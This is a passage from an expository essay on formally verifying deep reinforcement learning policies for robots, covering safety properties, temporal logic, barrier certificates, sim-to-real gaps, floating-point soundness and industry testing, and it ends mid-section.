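*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives a worked example of a safety property for a wheeled robot. The robot's policy receives five lidar distances scaled to between 0 and 1 (x₀ to x₄) and two numbers for the target's position (x₅ and x₆). It scores three actions, and y₀ is the score for moving forward. The table shows one way to derive such a property from the hazard.

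| Requirement | Assumption added |
|---|---|
| Do not hit anything | The lidar detects every person. It can't tell people from chairs, so everything counts as a person |
| Do not touch an obstacle while moving | The robot is not at fault if someone walks into it while it stands still |
| Do not drive forward if the gap is shorter than the distance needed to stop | The robot's top speed, its braking, the time between decisions and the speed of the obstacle |
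| Do not choose "forward" if the beam ahead reads 0.05 or less | The reading is accurate, and the obstacle is not between two beams |
| Apply this rule when the outer beams are clear | The robot has somewhere else to go |

The assumption about the obstacle's speed can matter more than all the others. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, decides ten times a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It may travel 0.1 metres before its next decision and another 0.25 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 0.35 metres and takes 0.6 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in that time, which raises the gap to 1.25 metres. But because the lidar can't distinguish people from walls, the robot would also have to stop 1.25 metres short of every wall, and it couldn't reach much of an ordinary building.

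Marzari and his co-authors assume that a reading above 0.05 is enough to prevent a collision at top speed. Their finished property is:

x₂ ∈ [0, 0.05], x₁ and x₃ ∈ [0.03, 0.08], x₀ and x₄ ∈ [0.95, 1], x₅ and x₆ ∈ [−1, 1] ⟹ y₀ < y₁ and y₀ < y₂

This property covers far fewer situations than the sentence "do not move forward with an obstacle in front". It restricts each lidar reading, apart from the one straight ahead, to a range 0.05 wide. If every combination of readings were equally likely, the property would apply to only about six in a million of the combinations where the beam ahead reads 0.05 or less. In a narrow corridor, where the outer beams never read 0.95, it would not apply at all. The example is only an illustration, and developers normally use several such rules, but each has gaps of this kind.

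The formula is also stricter than the sentence. If the scores are 2 for forward, 3 for left and 1 for right, the robot turns left, which is safe. The formula still counts this as a violation because forward scored higher than right. A similar example in the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues has a different problem. Their definition requires a condition that describes the unsafe outputs, but the example gives max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe ones. A reader can see what they meant, but a verifier would report a violation whenever the robot correctly turned away.

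### When the input is an image

The translation was possible because each lidar input is a distance. A single pixel has no such meaning, since a dark one could belong to a coat, a shadow or a doorway. To write the input condition for "a person is ahead", a developer would need a formula that holds for every image with a person ahead and for no others. With that formula, the developer could recognise people without a neural network. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to mathematically model the range of images a system might encounter.

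One way around this is to define the property using a second network that detects people. The property becomes "if the detector reports a person, do not move forward", which is easy to write. But if the detector misses someone in a wheelchair, the robot can hit them and still satisfy the property.

A more ambitious approach is to replace the camera with an image generator. Sydney Katz and Anthony Corso (2021) did this for the aircraft taxiing benchmark in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which let them write the requirement in terms of the aircraft's position instead of pixels. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines such a generator with statistical bounds that do not assume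 a particular probability distribution. Its guarantee covers the whole set of starting states but is partly probabilistic.

The runway is an easier case because the view depends mostly on where the aircraft is. "A person ahead" can't be described as briefly. An image generator would need inputs for clothing, posture, lighting and whatever hides part of the body, and someone would have to show that its images cover the people the robot will meet.

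### When one decision is not enough

Suppose a robot sees a person walk behind a pillar. Two seconds later, its lidar readings are the same as if nobody were there, but the robot should slow down. A rule based only on the current readings can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either keep the robot from passing any pillar or let it drive on and risk hitting the person.

A policy with memory could handle this, but the specification would have to cover that memory. The developer would need to know which values in the memory mean "a person went behind the pillar", and training does not label them. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists as an open question how to define what a verifier should check when decisions depend on history. Manganaris and colleagues found a few specification methods that handle randomness and a few that handle partial observation, but none that handles both.

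Progress is also difficult to specify. A robot that never moves satisfies every collision rule, so a developer also wants to require that it reaches its goal. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that proving this requires either a finite strategy that reaches the goal or a function that measures progress towards it. Straight-line distance to the goal fails as a measure when the robot has to move away from the goal to get round a wall. The length of the shortest path would work, but calculating it requires a map.

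Requirements about progress can also have useless solutions. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station. If the robot has no other task, the best solution is never to leave.

For legged robots, even collision and falling are hard to express as forbidden outputs. A four-legged robot's policy typically sends target angles to 12 joints. A bent knee is fine while the leg swings forward but may be disastrous while it carries the robot's weight, and even then the next few commands might let the robot recover. At 50 decisions a second, a fall that takes half a second involves 25 commands, or 300 joint targets, none of which need be unsafe on its own. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli acknowledge that writing properties for such machines by hand may not be feasible. A developer can still limit each joint's range, or require that a little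 sensor noise changes the command only slightly, but a robot that meets both requirements can still fall over.

### Requirements over time

Temporal logic is a precise notation for stating requirements on a robot's whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". It uses statements that are either true or false at each step. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, suits robots better because it adds measured quantities and time limits.

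Let d be the distance in metres to the nearest person and g the distance to the target. This STL formula requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from people for ten seconds and to get within 0.3 metres of the target during that time:

□[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇[0,10] (g ≤ 0.3)

Here is a short run, measured every two seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
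| d (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| g (m) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

STL gives both a verdict and a margin, called robustness. For "always", the margin is the smallest value of d − 0.5, which is 0.1 at six seconds. For "eventually", it is the largest value of 0.3 − g, which is 0.2 at ten seconds. Both parts must hold, so the formula's robustness is the smaller margin, 0.1, and the run passes. If d had been 0.4 at six seconds, the robustness would have been −0.1, and the run would have failed even though the robot arrived.

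The measurements may have missed a violation. If the distance to the nearest person can change by 0.5 metres per second, the person could have been as close as 0.15 metres between the fourth and sixth seconds.

A verifier can use the margin to check more than one run. Manganaris and colleagues describe a network, built by Hashemi and colleagues (2023), that takes the system's starting state and outputs the robustness of the run that follows. A standard neural network verifier can then search for a starting state with negative robustness. This method requires a model of how the system moves, and the accuracy of such models is a separate problem.

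Temporal logic makes the timing precise, but the developer still has to define d. A simulator provides the distance to the nearest person, while a physical robot has to estimate it from its sensors. The formula also does not include speed. A robot 0.6 metres from someone and approaching at 2 metres per second still satisfies d ≥ 0.5, although it may already be too late to stop. Mitsch notes that developers who use STL have to write predictive conditions for such cases carefully by hand.

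It is easy to make mistakes in the notation as well. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with an office robot that must never visit the conference room while it is occupied. They write the rule as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C, where C means that the robot is in the room. By the usual conventions, □ applies only to C_busy, so the formula means "if the room is occupied forever, the robot is not in it now". A robot could enter during any meeting without breaking this rule, as long as the room is unoccupied at some point. The rule they describe in words needs brackets: □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

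### Where the rules could come from

Specification mining automatically extracts rules from recorded behaviour or other informal material. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli built a version called CROP that learns from accidents in simulation. When the robot collides, CROP takes the sensor readings from the step before, puts a small range around each one, and forbids the action the robot chose. It merges similar rules by widening the ranges to cover both. During training, the policy then loses reward for breaking these rules.

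In an environment not seen in training, policies trained with CROP had an average collision cost of 1.8, compared with 2.4 for policies trained with a plain collision penalty. The spread between training runs was 0.9 for CROP and 0.5 for the plain penalty, so the difference may be due to chance, and the collected rules may add little to the collision signal that produced them. The team also ran CROP policies on a physical Turtlebot, but only for a qualitative comparison.

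CROP's rules can also forbid the wrong action. If a robot crashes because it was going too fast to stop, the mistake happened several steps before the crash, but CROP forbids only the last action. If a moving obstacle ran into a robot that was standing still, CROP would forbid standing still.

Other mining methods learn temporal logic formulas from demonstrations. According to Manganaris and colleagues, signal temporal logic (STL) allows so many formulas that searching all of them is intractable, and a finite recording can't directly show that something holds forever. Most methods also learn unconditional rules from complete recordings. A verifier that checks one step at a time needs conditional rules about inputs and outputs, and their survey lists learning such rules as future work.

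Language models can draft formulas from written requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, with five attempts each. On average, about 75 per cent of first attempts were correct. The results ranged from 100 per cent for the easiest requirement to 17 per cent for the hardest, which four of the six models never got right. More attempts help only if somebody can recognise the correct formula among the wrong ones, and a developer who can't write temporal logic may not be able to do that.

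Some of the errors come from ambiguous requirements. For example, "keep away from people and forklifts that are moving" leaves unclear whether the robot may approach people who are standing still. *LTLGuard* (2026), which helps smaller language models write LTL, points out that an earlier evaluation counted plausible readings as wrong if they differed from the one the expert intended. That makes the models look worse than they are, but a robot still needs the intended reading. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with sentences that have more than one grammatical reading, and *ClarifySTL* (2026) uses an interactive agent to clarify the requirement. Asking the engineer is probably the right approach, because only the engineer knows which reading is intended.

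Safety engineers find requirements through a procedure called hazard analysis. They list the ways a machine could cause harm, judge how severe and how likely each one is, and set requirements for those that matter. This is probably the best protection against forgetting a hazard, since mining depends on what the recordings contain and a language model depends on what people ask it to translate. Studies of DRL policies have usually been less systematic. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli describe earlier work as using three to five hand-written rules.

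Hazard analysis produces requirements about the world, which must still be translated into rules that a policy can be checked against. Mitsch proposes automating part of this translation. An engineer writes down the basic requirement, such as "never collide", and equations for how the machine moves, leaving blanks for the conditions under which each action is safe. Proof tools then fill in the blanks. For the braking robot, they would derive the gap of 0.35 metres and how it changes with speed. A neural network verifier could then check the policy against the completed rules. Many of the tools exist separately, but Mitsch only sketches the combination and does not demonstrate it on a robot.

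### Is a partial specification worth proving?

Some critics argue that nobody can specify safety in the physical world well enough for proofs to matter much. Their main targets are proposals for AI systems with guaranteed physical effects, such as those by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in 2023 and by David Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024. A proof is about symbols, so guaranteeing that a robot will never hurt anyone would require a formal definition of harm, an accurate model of people and their surroundings, and precise measurements of the starting situation. The critics expect guarantees only about rough approximations, over short periods. They also point out that, despite enormous investment, self-driving cars still come without a proof that they will not crash.

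Defenders reply that most verification requires a much narrower claim than the one being criticised. For example, a developer can prove that a policy never selects "forward" when the reading ahead is below a given value, without defining harm or modelling people.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives some support to the defenders. The team trained more than 250 policies to move a dot around obstacles on a plane and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found a case where each one broke a very simple rule, which was not to take a step longer than the free distance in that direction. In a separate measurement, the five had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent, so the faults were not just theoretical. If those are rates per run, 100 trials would usually include no collisions.

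One result from the CROP experiments supports the critics. The team also trained policies with a penalty for breaking hand-written rules, such as not moving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. When the team formally checked five such rules, these policies broke them less often overall than policies trained with the plain collision penalty. But in the new environment, their collision cost was 84.9, compared with 2.4 for the plain penalty. Much of this may come from robots that got stuck against an obstacle and kept colliding, since a collision did not end the run, but obeying the written rules was still a very poor guide to avoiding collisions.

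I think both sides are partly right, because an incomplete specification limits proofs more than counterexamples. A counterexample is useful no matter how many hazards the developer forgot, provided the robot can actually encounter that input, whereas a proof covers only the hazards the developer wrote down. The defenders' evidence therefore supports verification as a way to find faults much more than as a certificate of safety. But falsification also finds faults, usually with less computation, although it can miss some, as it did in the Turtlebot study.

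Certificates are most convincing when the hazard can be described in terms of the network's outputs alone. If a robot arm breaks when a motor receives a command above a certain limit, then "never output a command above this limit" is the whole requirement.

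## Does a proof about a model hold for the physical robot?

An engineer can prove a limit on motor commands without a model of the robot, because the limit concerns only the policy's output. Most requirements concern what happens after the command, such as whether the robot hits a wall. An engineer also needs equations for how the robot moves and what its sensors measure to prove these. If the equations are wrong, the robot can crash even though the proof contains no mistake. The racing-car trials of 2020 are a good test of how much this matters, because Ivanov and colleagues drove the car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in their model.

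### Two ways to cover every run

Reachability analysis computes the set of states a system could reach from its possible starting states, usually over a fixed period. For the cart that started between 0 and 0.25, with a wall at 0.7, simple bounds gave a false alarm because they treated the cart's position and its next advance as unrelated. Better tools track how the two are related. Flow*, a widely used reachability program, describes each state by a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. The cart's position is x and its advance is 0.5 − x, so they add up to exactly 0.5 and the false alarm disappears. In harder problems, the error intervals still grow over time.

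A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the run. It is a function V that gives every state a number, and the verifier only has to check what happens to that number in a single step. One kind of certificate, a barrier function, uses two thresholds, β and a larger α, and must meet three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state;
- if V(x) ≤ β, then V is still at most β one step later.

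Since V starts at or below β and can't rise above it, the system never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs.

For the cart, V(x) = x meets all three conditions with β = 0.5 and α = 0.7. The starting positions are all below 0.5, and the unsafe positions are all 0.7 or more. From any position up to 0.5, the network outputs 0.5 − x, which takes the cart to 0.5.

A Lyapunov function is used to prove that a system moves toward its target. Its value is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls over time, like energy in a system with friction. The cart's remaining distance, 0.5 − x, is a Lyapunov function for positions up to 0.5 because it drops to zero in one step.

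The difficulty with certificates is that somebody has to find V. If nobody finds one, the system may still be safe.

### A certificate for docking

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a second neural network as V. Their policy steers a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another, using thrusters that push with up to 1 newton in each of two directions. Its speed limit rises from 0.2 metres per second at the dock to about 0.22 at ten metres away. The team modelled the motion with a standard linear approximation of how two nearby craft move in orbit.

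Their certificate proves safety and arrival together. It keeps the first two conditions and strengthens the third so that, outside the docking area, whenever V(x) ≤ β, V must fall by at least a small amount ε in the next step. V has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever, and the craft must eventually dock.

The team trained the policy and the certificate together. The verifier Marabou then searched for a state that broke one of the conditions. Each time it found one, the team added nearby states to the training data and trained again, until Marabou found no more. The networks were small, with two layers of 20 neurons for the policy and two layers of 30 for the certificate.

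The usual form of this method succeeded only once within a 12-hour limit, for starting positions up to one metre from the dock in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V's values in the docking area and the unsafe region in advance, so that the network didn't have to learn them. This extended the range to three metres, although only two of five attempts succeeded at that distance. To go further, they trained a sequence of policies, each steering the craft into the region that the next one's certificate covers. Five policies covered 11 metres in each direction, and the fastest attempt took 5.7 hours in total.

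The reachability tools at ARCH-COMP have so far failed to verify a similar speed limit, but they have to analyse the network they are given, whereas Mandal and colleagues could change the policy until a certificate existed. A developer who already has a policy that works well would have to retrain it to use this method, which might reduce its performance.

The proof also leaves little room for error in the model. It assumes that the thrusters deliver exactly the force commanded and that the policy receives the exact position and speed. It guarantees that V falls by at least ε, which is only 10⁻⁷ per step. The training target was a fall of about 10⁻⁴, but the verifier confirmed only 10⁻⁷. If a weak thruster raised V by more than the model's predicted fall for a step, the proof would no longer apply to that step.

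### The racing car's model

The F1/10, a small racing car, can reach about 64 kilometres per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues ran it much more slowly, at a constant throttle. The policy controlled only the steering, which it could turn up to 15 degrees to either side.

They modelled the car as a bicycle, with one front wheel and one rear wheel. With position (x, y), speed v, heading θ, throttle u and steering angle δ, the equations are:

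ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ

v̇ = 1.633 × (0.2(u − 4) − v)

θ̇ = v tan δ / 0.45

The dots mean rates of change, and 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. At the chosen throttle, u = 16, the speed settles at 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres per second. The model leaves out sideways slip because most of the tools cannot handle the function that describes it. The team saw that leaving it out made little difference to the model's predictions at such low speeds.

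The lidar model uses basic geometry. If a wall is at a perpendicular distance d, a ray at an angle φ to the perpendicular should measure d / cos φ. Readings from rays nearly parallel to a wall are therefore very sensitive to the car's heading. With a wall 0.75 metres away, a ray at 80 degrees measures 4.3 metres and a ray at 81 degrees measures 4.8. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier must follow each possibility separately.

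The team trained the policies with two DRL algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG and a later refinement called TD3. A policy earned 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. Outside the corners, it also lost points for steering sharply, because the team wanted smooth policies that would be easier to verify.

Verisig, the team's own tool, converts a tanh network into a system of differential equations so that Flow* can analyse the network and the car together. The team split the car's 20-centimetre range of possible starting positions into 40 pieces of 0.5 centimetres each, and used smaller pieces if the bounds were too loose.

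For the slowest controller, each piece took 6.4 hours on average, or more than ten days of processor time for all 40. The network accounted for less than a fifth of this time, and the car and the lidar for the rest. The claim that Verisig can handle about 40 rays is based on one controller with 41 rays, and two of that controller's 100 pieces were unfinished after 24 hours. Both attempts with 61 rays failed.

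### Twelve controllers in a hallway

All 12 controllers that the team drove in the hallway used 21 rays. The team had covered most of the reflective surfaces in one of the hallway's two versions. The table shows how many of ten seven-second runs ended without the car hitting a wall.

| Controller (neurons per layer) | Size of starting pieces in the proof | Surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
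| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | No proof | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | No proof | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
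| TD3 128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs, or 91 per cent. The ten controllers with a proof avoided them in 90 of 100. If the model had been accurate, those ten would have had no crashes. The test was also easier to pass than the property in the proof, which required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. A run counted as safe even if the car passed a centimetre from a wall.

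Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was "strongly correlated" with safe behaviour in this setting. I don't think the table supports this, because the two controllers without a proof avoided the walls in 19 of 20 runs, slightly better than the others. Two controllers are too few to show that proofs make no difference. The results mainly show that policies trained in a fairly accurate model usually worked in a matching hallway, with or without a proof.

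In the unmodified hallway, only 72 of 120 runs were safe. The TD3 controllers had 50 safe runs out of 60, and the DDPG controllers had 22 out of 60. The TD3 controllers were also easier to verify, since all six passed with the largest starting pieces. Among the DDPG controllers, however, those that were easier to verify did not drive more safely. The easiest to verify had two safe runs, while one without a proof had eight. The training algorithm could explain both the TD3 controllers' easier proofs and their safer driving.

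### Which assumption failed

The lidar violated the assumption that every ray returns the distance to the nearest wall in its path. When a reflective surface deflects a ray, the lidar registers no obstacle, so a nearby wall can look like open corridor.

The rest of the sensor model was fairly accurate. When the team parked the car at known positions, more than 90 per cent of the undeflected rays were within 5 centimetres of the predictions. Ivanov and colleagues attributed the crashes in the covered hallway to lidar faults as well, because they could not eliminate every reflection. They blamed none of the crashes on the motion model, although the trials were not designed to test it separately.

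The team reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five random rays near the corner. Four controllers drove safely in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs. In the unmodified hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 40, 90 and 90 per cent of runs. The percentages differ, but the two controllers that were least safe in the hallway were also the least safe in simulation.

If the sensor model had allowed rays to go missing, a sound verifier could not have proved the property for these four controllers, because the simulated crashes are counterexamples. The team would have learned of the problem before driving the car. They would then have needed a policy that tolerates missing rays, which they could not train with either algorithm.

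With such a policy, computing time would probably have become the obstacle, because five missing rays out of 21 can be chosen in 20,349 ways and the car takes about 70 readings in seven seconds. A verifier could avoid listing the combinations by letting every ray return anything from the true distance to the maximum of 5 metres, but the bounds on the steering would then probably be too wide to prove anything. With a map of the reflective surfaces, the faults could be predicted from the car's position. But the team didn't know how reflective the surfaces were, and a proof based on the map would apply only to that hallway. Everett lists realistic models of cameras and lidar among the open problems for closed-loop verification.

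### The network on the robot's computer

Even with perfect models of the car and the lidar, the verified network may differ from the one that runs on the robot. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds its results. For example, the common 32-bit floating-point format can't store 2²⁴ + 1, so the computer rounds it down to 2²⁴. A computer that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

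Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's result. They darkened test images until a verifier could only just establish that no permitted change would alter the classifier's answer. Then they tried to find tiny random changes that made the program running the classifier give a different answer. They tested 64 images on each of five implementations of the same calculation and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest implementation, which rounds less accurately, failed for 32 of the 64 images, and the most reliable one failed for eight.

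CROWN, which computes looser bounds, did not certify any of the darkened images Jia and Rinard gave it, so it avoided these errors. They could still make it produce a wrong result with a network they had built for the purpose.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. One neuron calculates a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the classifier works normally or gives wrong answers. In one version, accuracy was 98.1 per cent at one numerical precision and 0.1 per cent at another. In another version, the classifier ran on a graphics processor and gave wrong answers when it processed images one at a time but correct ones when it processed ten together. The team tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed at least two of the hidden switches.

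For a team that trained its own robot policy, this is probably the least serious mismatch. The studies used image classifiers, and Szász and colleagues planted the faults deliberately. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny compared with a lidar error of 5 centimetres, and changing a car's steering angle by a millionth of a degree will not make it crash. Rounding matters more when a policy's two best actions have almost equal scores, or when a proof has a very small margin. The docking certificate has such a margin, because its guaranteed fall of 10⁻⁷ is less than twice the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1.

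Quantisation, which replaces a network's weights with low-precision numbers so that it runs faster on a small computer, can change the network much more than ordinary rounding does. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) cites earlier findings that verifiers built for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones. A developer who quantises a policy after verifying it therefore needs to verify it again. If the verifier supports quantised networks, quantisation can help, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers stay within range. Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as one way to make the verified and deployed calculations match. For networks that stay in floating point, Szász and colleagues explain that a verifier's bounds can be sound if the robot's computer always does its calculations in the same order and the verifier uses the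 same order, precision and rounding.

### Measuring the gap

Small errors in the motion model can matter as much as large ones in the sensors. Suppose the physical cart stops at 0.51 instead of 0.5. The network's output there is 0.01, so the cart moves on to 0.52, then 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66, and hits the wall on the next step. The certificate was correct for the model but covered only positions up to 0.5.

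A controller that outputs 0.5 − x everywhere would reverse the cart whenever it went too far. It is identical to the original controller for positions up to 0.5, so the original proof holds for both. An engineer can tell them apart by adding an error w between −0.01 and 0.01 to the motion model. The original controller then has a counterexample, but the new one always brings the cart to within 0.01 of its target, so V(x) = x is still a valid certificate for it, now with β = 0.51.

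This only works if the engineer knows how large the error can be. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured it on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. For each sample, they sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its movement over one step of the model with the model's prediction. They used the largest difference among the samples as their estimate of the maximum error.

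The reliability of this estimate depends on the number of measurements, by the same 3/ε rule as for random testing. After 600 measurements on the Robotarium, the team could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of further measurements would exceed the estimate. They took 100 measurements on the four-legged robot, which gave a limit of 3 per cent.

They then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the simulation. They tried at least ten sets of controllers and kept those that completed at least 99 per cent of randomly generated obstacle courses, again with 95 per cent confidence. The chosen controllers then ran on hardware without further tuning and succeeded in all 40 test runs on the Robotarium and all ten on the four-legged robot. Akella and colleagues don't say the controllers were trained with DRL, but the method needs only simulated runs, so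 it could be used for a DRL policy too.

The guarantee has weaknesses that 50 successful runs can't rule out. The bound on the gap applies to a single step, but a run could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, 63 per cent of 200-step runs would exceed it at least once. The simulated disturbances are also independent from one step to the next, so they partly cancel out. Real errors, such as those from a worn motor, often push in the same direction at every step, so they add up.

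An earlier method from the same team compares whole runs instead. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames tested whether a four-legged Unitree A1 could reach a commanded speed and hold it. They scored each run by its margin, which is negative if the robot fails. In simulation, the worst margin was 0.014, a narrow pass. They then searched for the command that made the simulated and physical margins differ most. The largest difference was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on an outdoor ramp.

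The simulated margin of 0.014 is positive, so anyone relying on the simulation alone would have approved the controller. Subtracting the laboratory gap of 0.105 gives −0.091, which means the simulation can't guarantee success, though it doesn't prove that the robot will fail. In the worst laboratory run the robot did fail, with a margin of −0.045. The team thought the battery had probably lost charge, so the motors could no longer sustain the highest speed.

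A single bound on the gap suits errors that stay fairly small, such as a slightly weak motor. It would not have helped with the racing car, where a deflected lidar ray that should measure 1 metre can measure 5. A bound wide enough to cover that error would allow almost any reading on every ray, and no policy that relies on lidar could then be proved safe. The team would also have needed a limit on how many rays can fail at once, and that number depends on the building the car drives in.

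## What do robot makers rely on instead, and do safety rules ask for more?

The number of lidar rays that fail at once depends on the building, so it is hard to include in a proof. A company can measure it by running its robot in the building. Robot makers that describe their methods publicly do roughly this, after testing in simulation. They also fit the robot with simpler devices that can slow or stop it, whatever the policy does.

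### From simulation to the customer's site

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how the company checks software changes for Spot, its four-legged robot, before customers get them. Engineers tested the learned walking policy in many parallel simulations of increasingly difficult scenarios, then on physical robots. According to Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*, the policy works with model predictive control, a conventional method that plans movements using equations for the robot's motion.

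The Swiss company ANYbotics sells ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot that also walks with a controller based on reinforcement learning. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tests new navigation software in simulation, then at its own test sites, then at the sites of pilot customers. The researchers added a falsification program called Surrealist to the simulation stage. It starts from a scene that an engineer has drawn, such as two boxes with a gap between them, and moves, resizes and rotates the boxes in search of arrangements that bring the robot closer to an obstacle.

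Surrealist built 429 scenes that were difficult for one experimental navigation algorithm. The robot reached its goal in 40.3 per cent of them. In 42.2 per cent, a separate collision layer halted the robot because its speed would have taken it into an obstacle. A newer algorithm succeeded in 71.2 per cent of the same scenes, and the collision layer halted the robot in 7.7 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to failure rates in daily use, because Surrealist picked the scenes for their difficulty. They might also overstate the newer algorithm's advantage, because the scenes were picked to be difficult for the first algorithm. But the newer algorithm still succeeded in 68.3 per cent of 422 scenes that Surrealist built to be difficult for it.

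Eight ANYbotics engineers, three of whom had used Surrealist themselves, answered a survey about it. All eight rated it effective at finding unknown failures, and one would not release a navigation algorithm without it. Two of the five people who wrote the paper worked at ANYbotics, so this was a friendly audience. Field tests were still necessary, and they revealed two new types of failure in the released software. The company then tried to reproduce these in simulation with Surrealist.

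Most practitioners seem to have given little thought to formal verification a few years earlier. For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (2020), Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and kept the answers of the ten who worked on robots. The 12 testing practices they identified included field tests, the use of recorded sensor data and nightly software checks, but not proof. Ten people are too few to show how common a practice is, but their complaints suggest why proofs were rare. Some reported pressure from clients and sponsors to deliver quickly instead of writing tests, and a team that has no time to write tests is unlikely to write formal specifications. Others had trouble deciding what counted as correct, for example when a robot stops 5 centimetres from its target.

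Five of the ten also considered simulators too inaccurate and preferred to test on the real robot, despite the danger. One described a robot arm that hit a tester's knee. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) found that 85 per cent of the 82 developers it surveyed had used simulation for testing. Both findings can be true, because developers can use a simulator without trusting it enough to skip the field test. Practitioners surveyed for *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020) also stressed real-world testing, but still named robustness and validation as their biggest challenges.

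Researchers have studied testing in simulation more than testing in the real world. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) sorts 247 papers on robot testing by topic, with 43 about testing in simulation and 13 about testing in the real world. Practitioners therefore have less research to draw on for field tests.

### What a clean record proves

The 3/ε rule for random testing also works in reverse. After n independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is:

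p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The table assumes that a run takes ten minutes.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Under 2 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 5.7 years |

A hundred robots could complete the runs in the last row in three weeks, which is feasible for a company with a large fleet but not for a laboratory with one prototype. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high, because a thousand robots making 20 runs a day each would have one failure between them every five days on average. A single failure during the trials raises the number of runs needed for the same bound to about 474,000. If engineers then change the policy to fix the fault, strictly speaking they have to restart the count.

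The formula also requires independent runs under the conditions the robot will face in use. Suppose a company drives its robot 300,000 times through the same 20 corridors, and whether it crashes depends only on the corridor. The 300,000 runs then give no more evidence about a new corridor than 20 independent runs would, and the bound is 14 per cent. Runs can also be linked by weather, worn motors, a shared software fault, or a careful operator who keeps the robot out of awkward places.

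### Putting the trials inside training

Simulated runs cost much less, so a developer can use them to decide when training is finished. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, did this for a pole balanced on a cart and for a quadrotor. They trained their own controllers with an evolution strategy rather than DRL. An evolution strategy makes small random changes to a network's weights, runs the altered networks, and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored better.

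The procedure works as follows:

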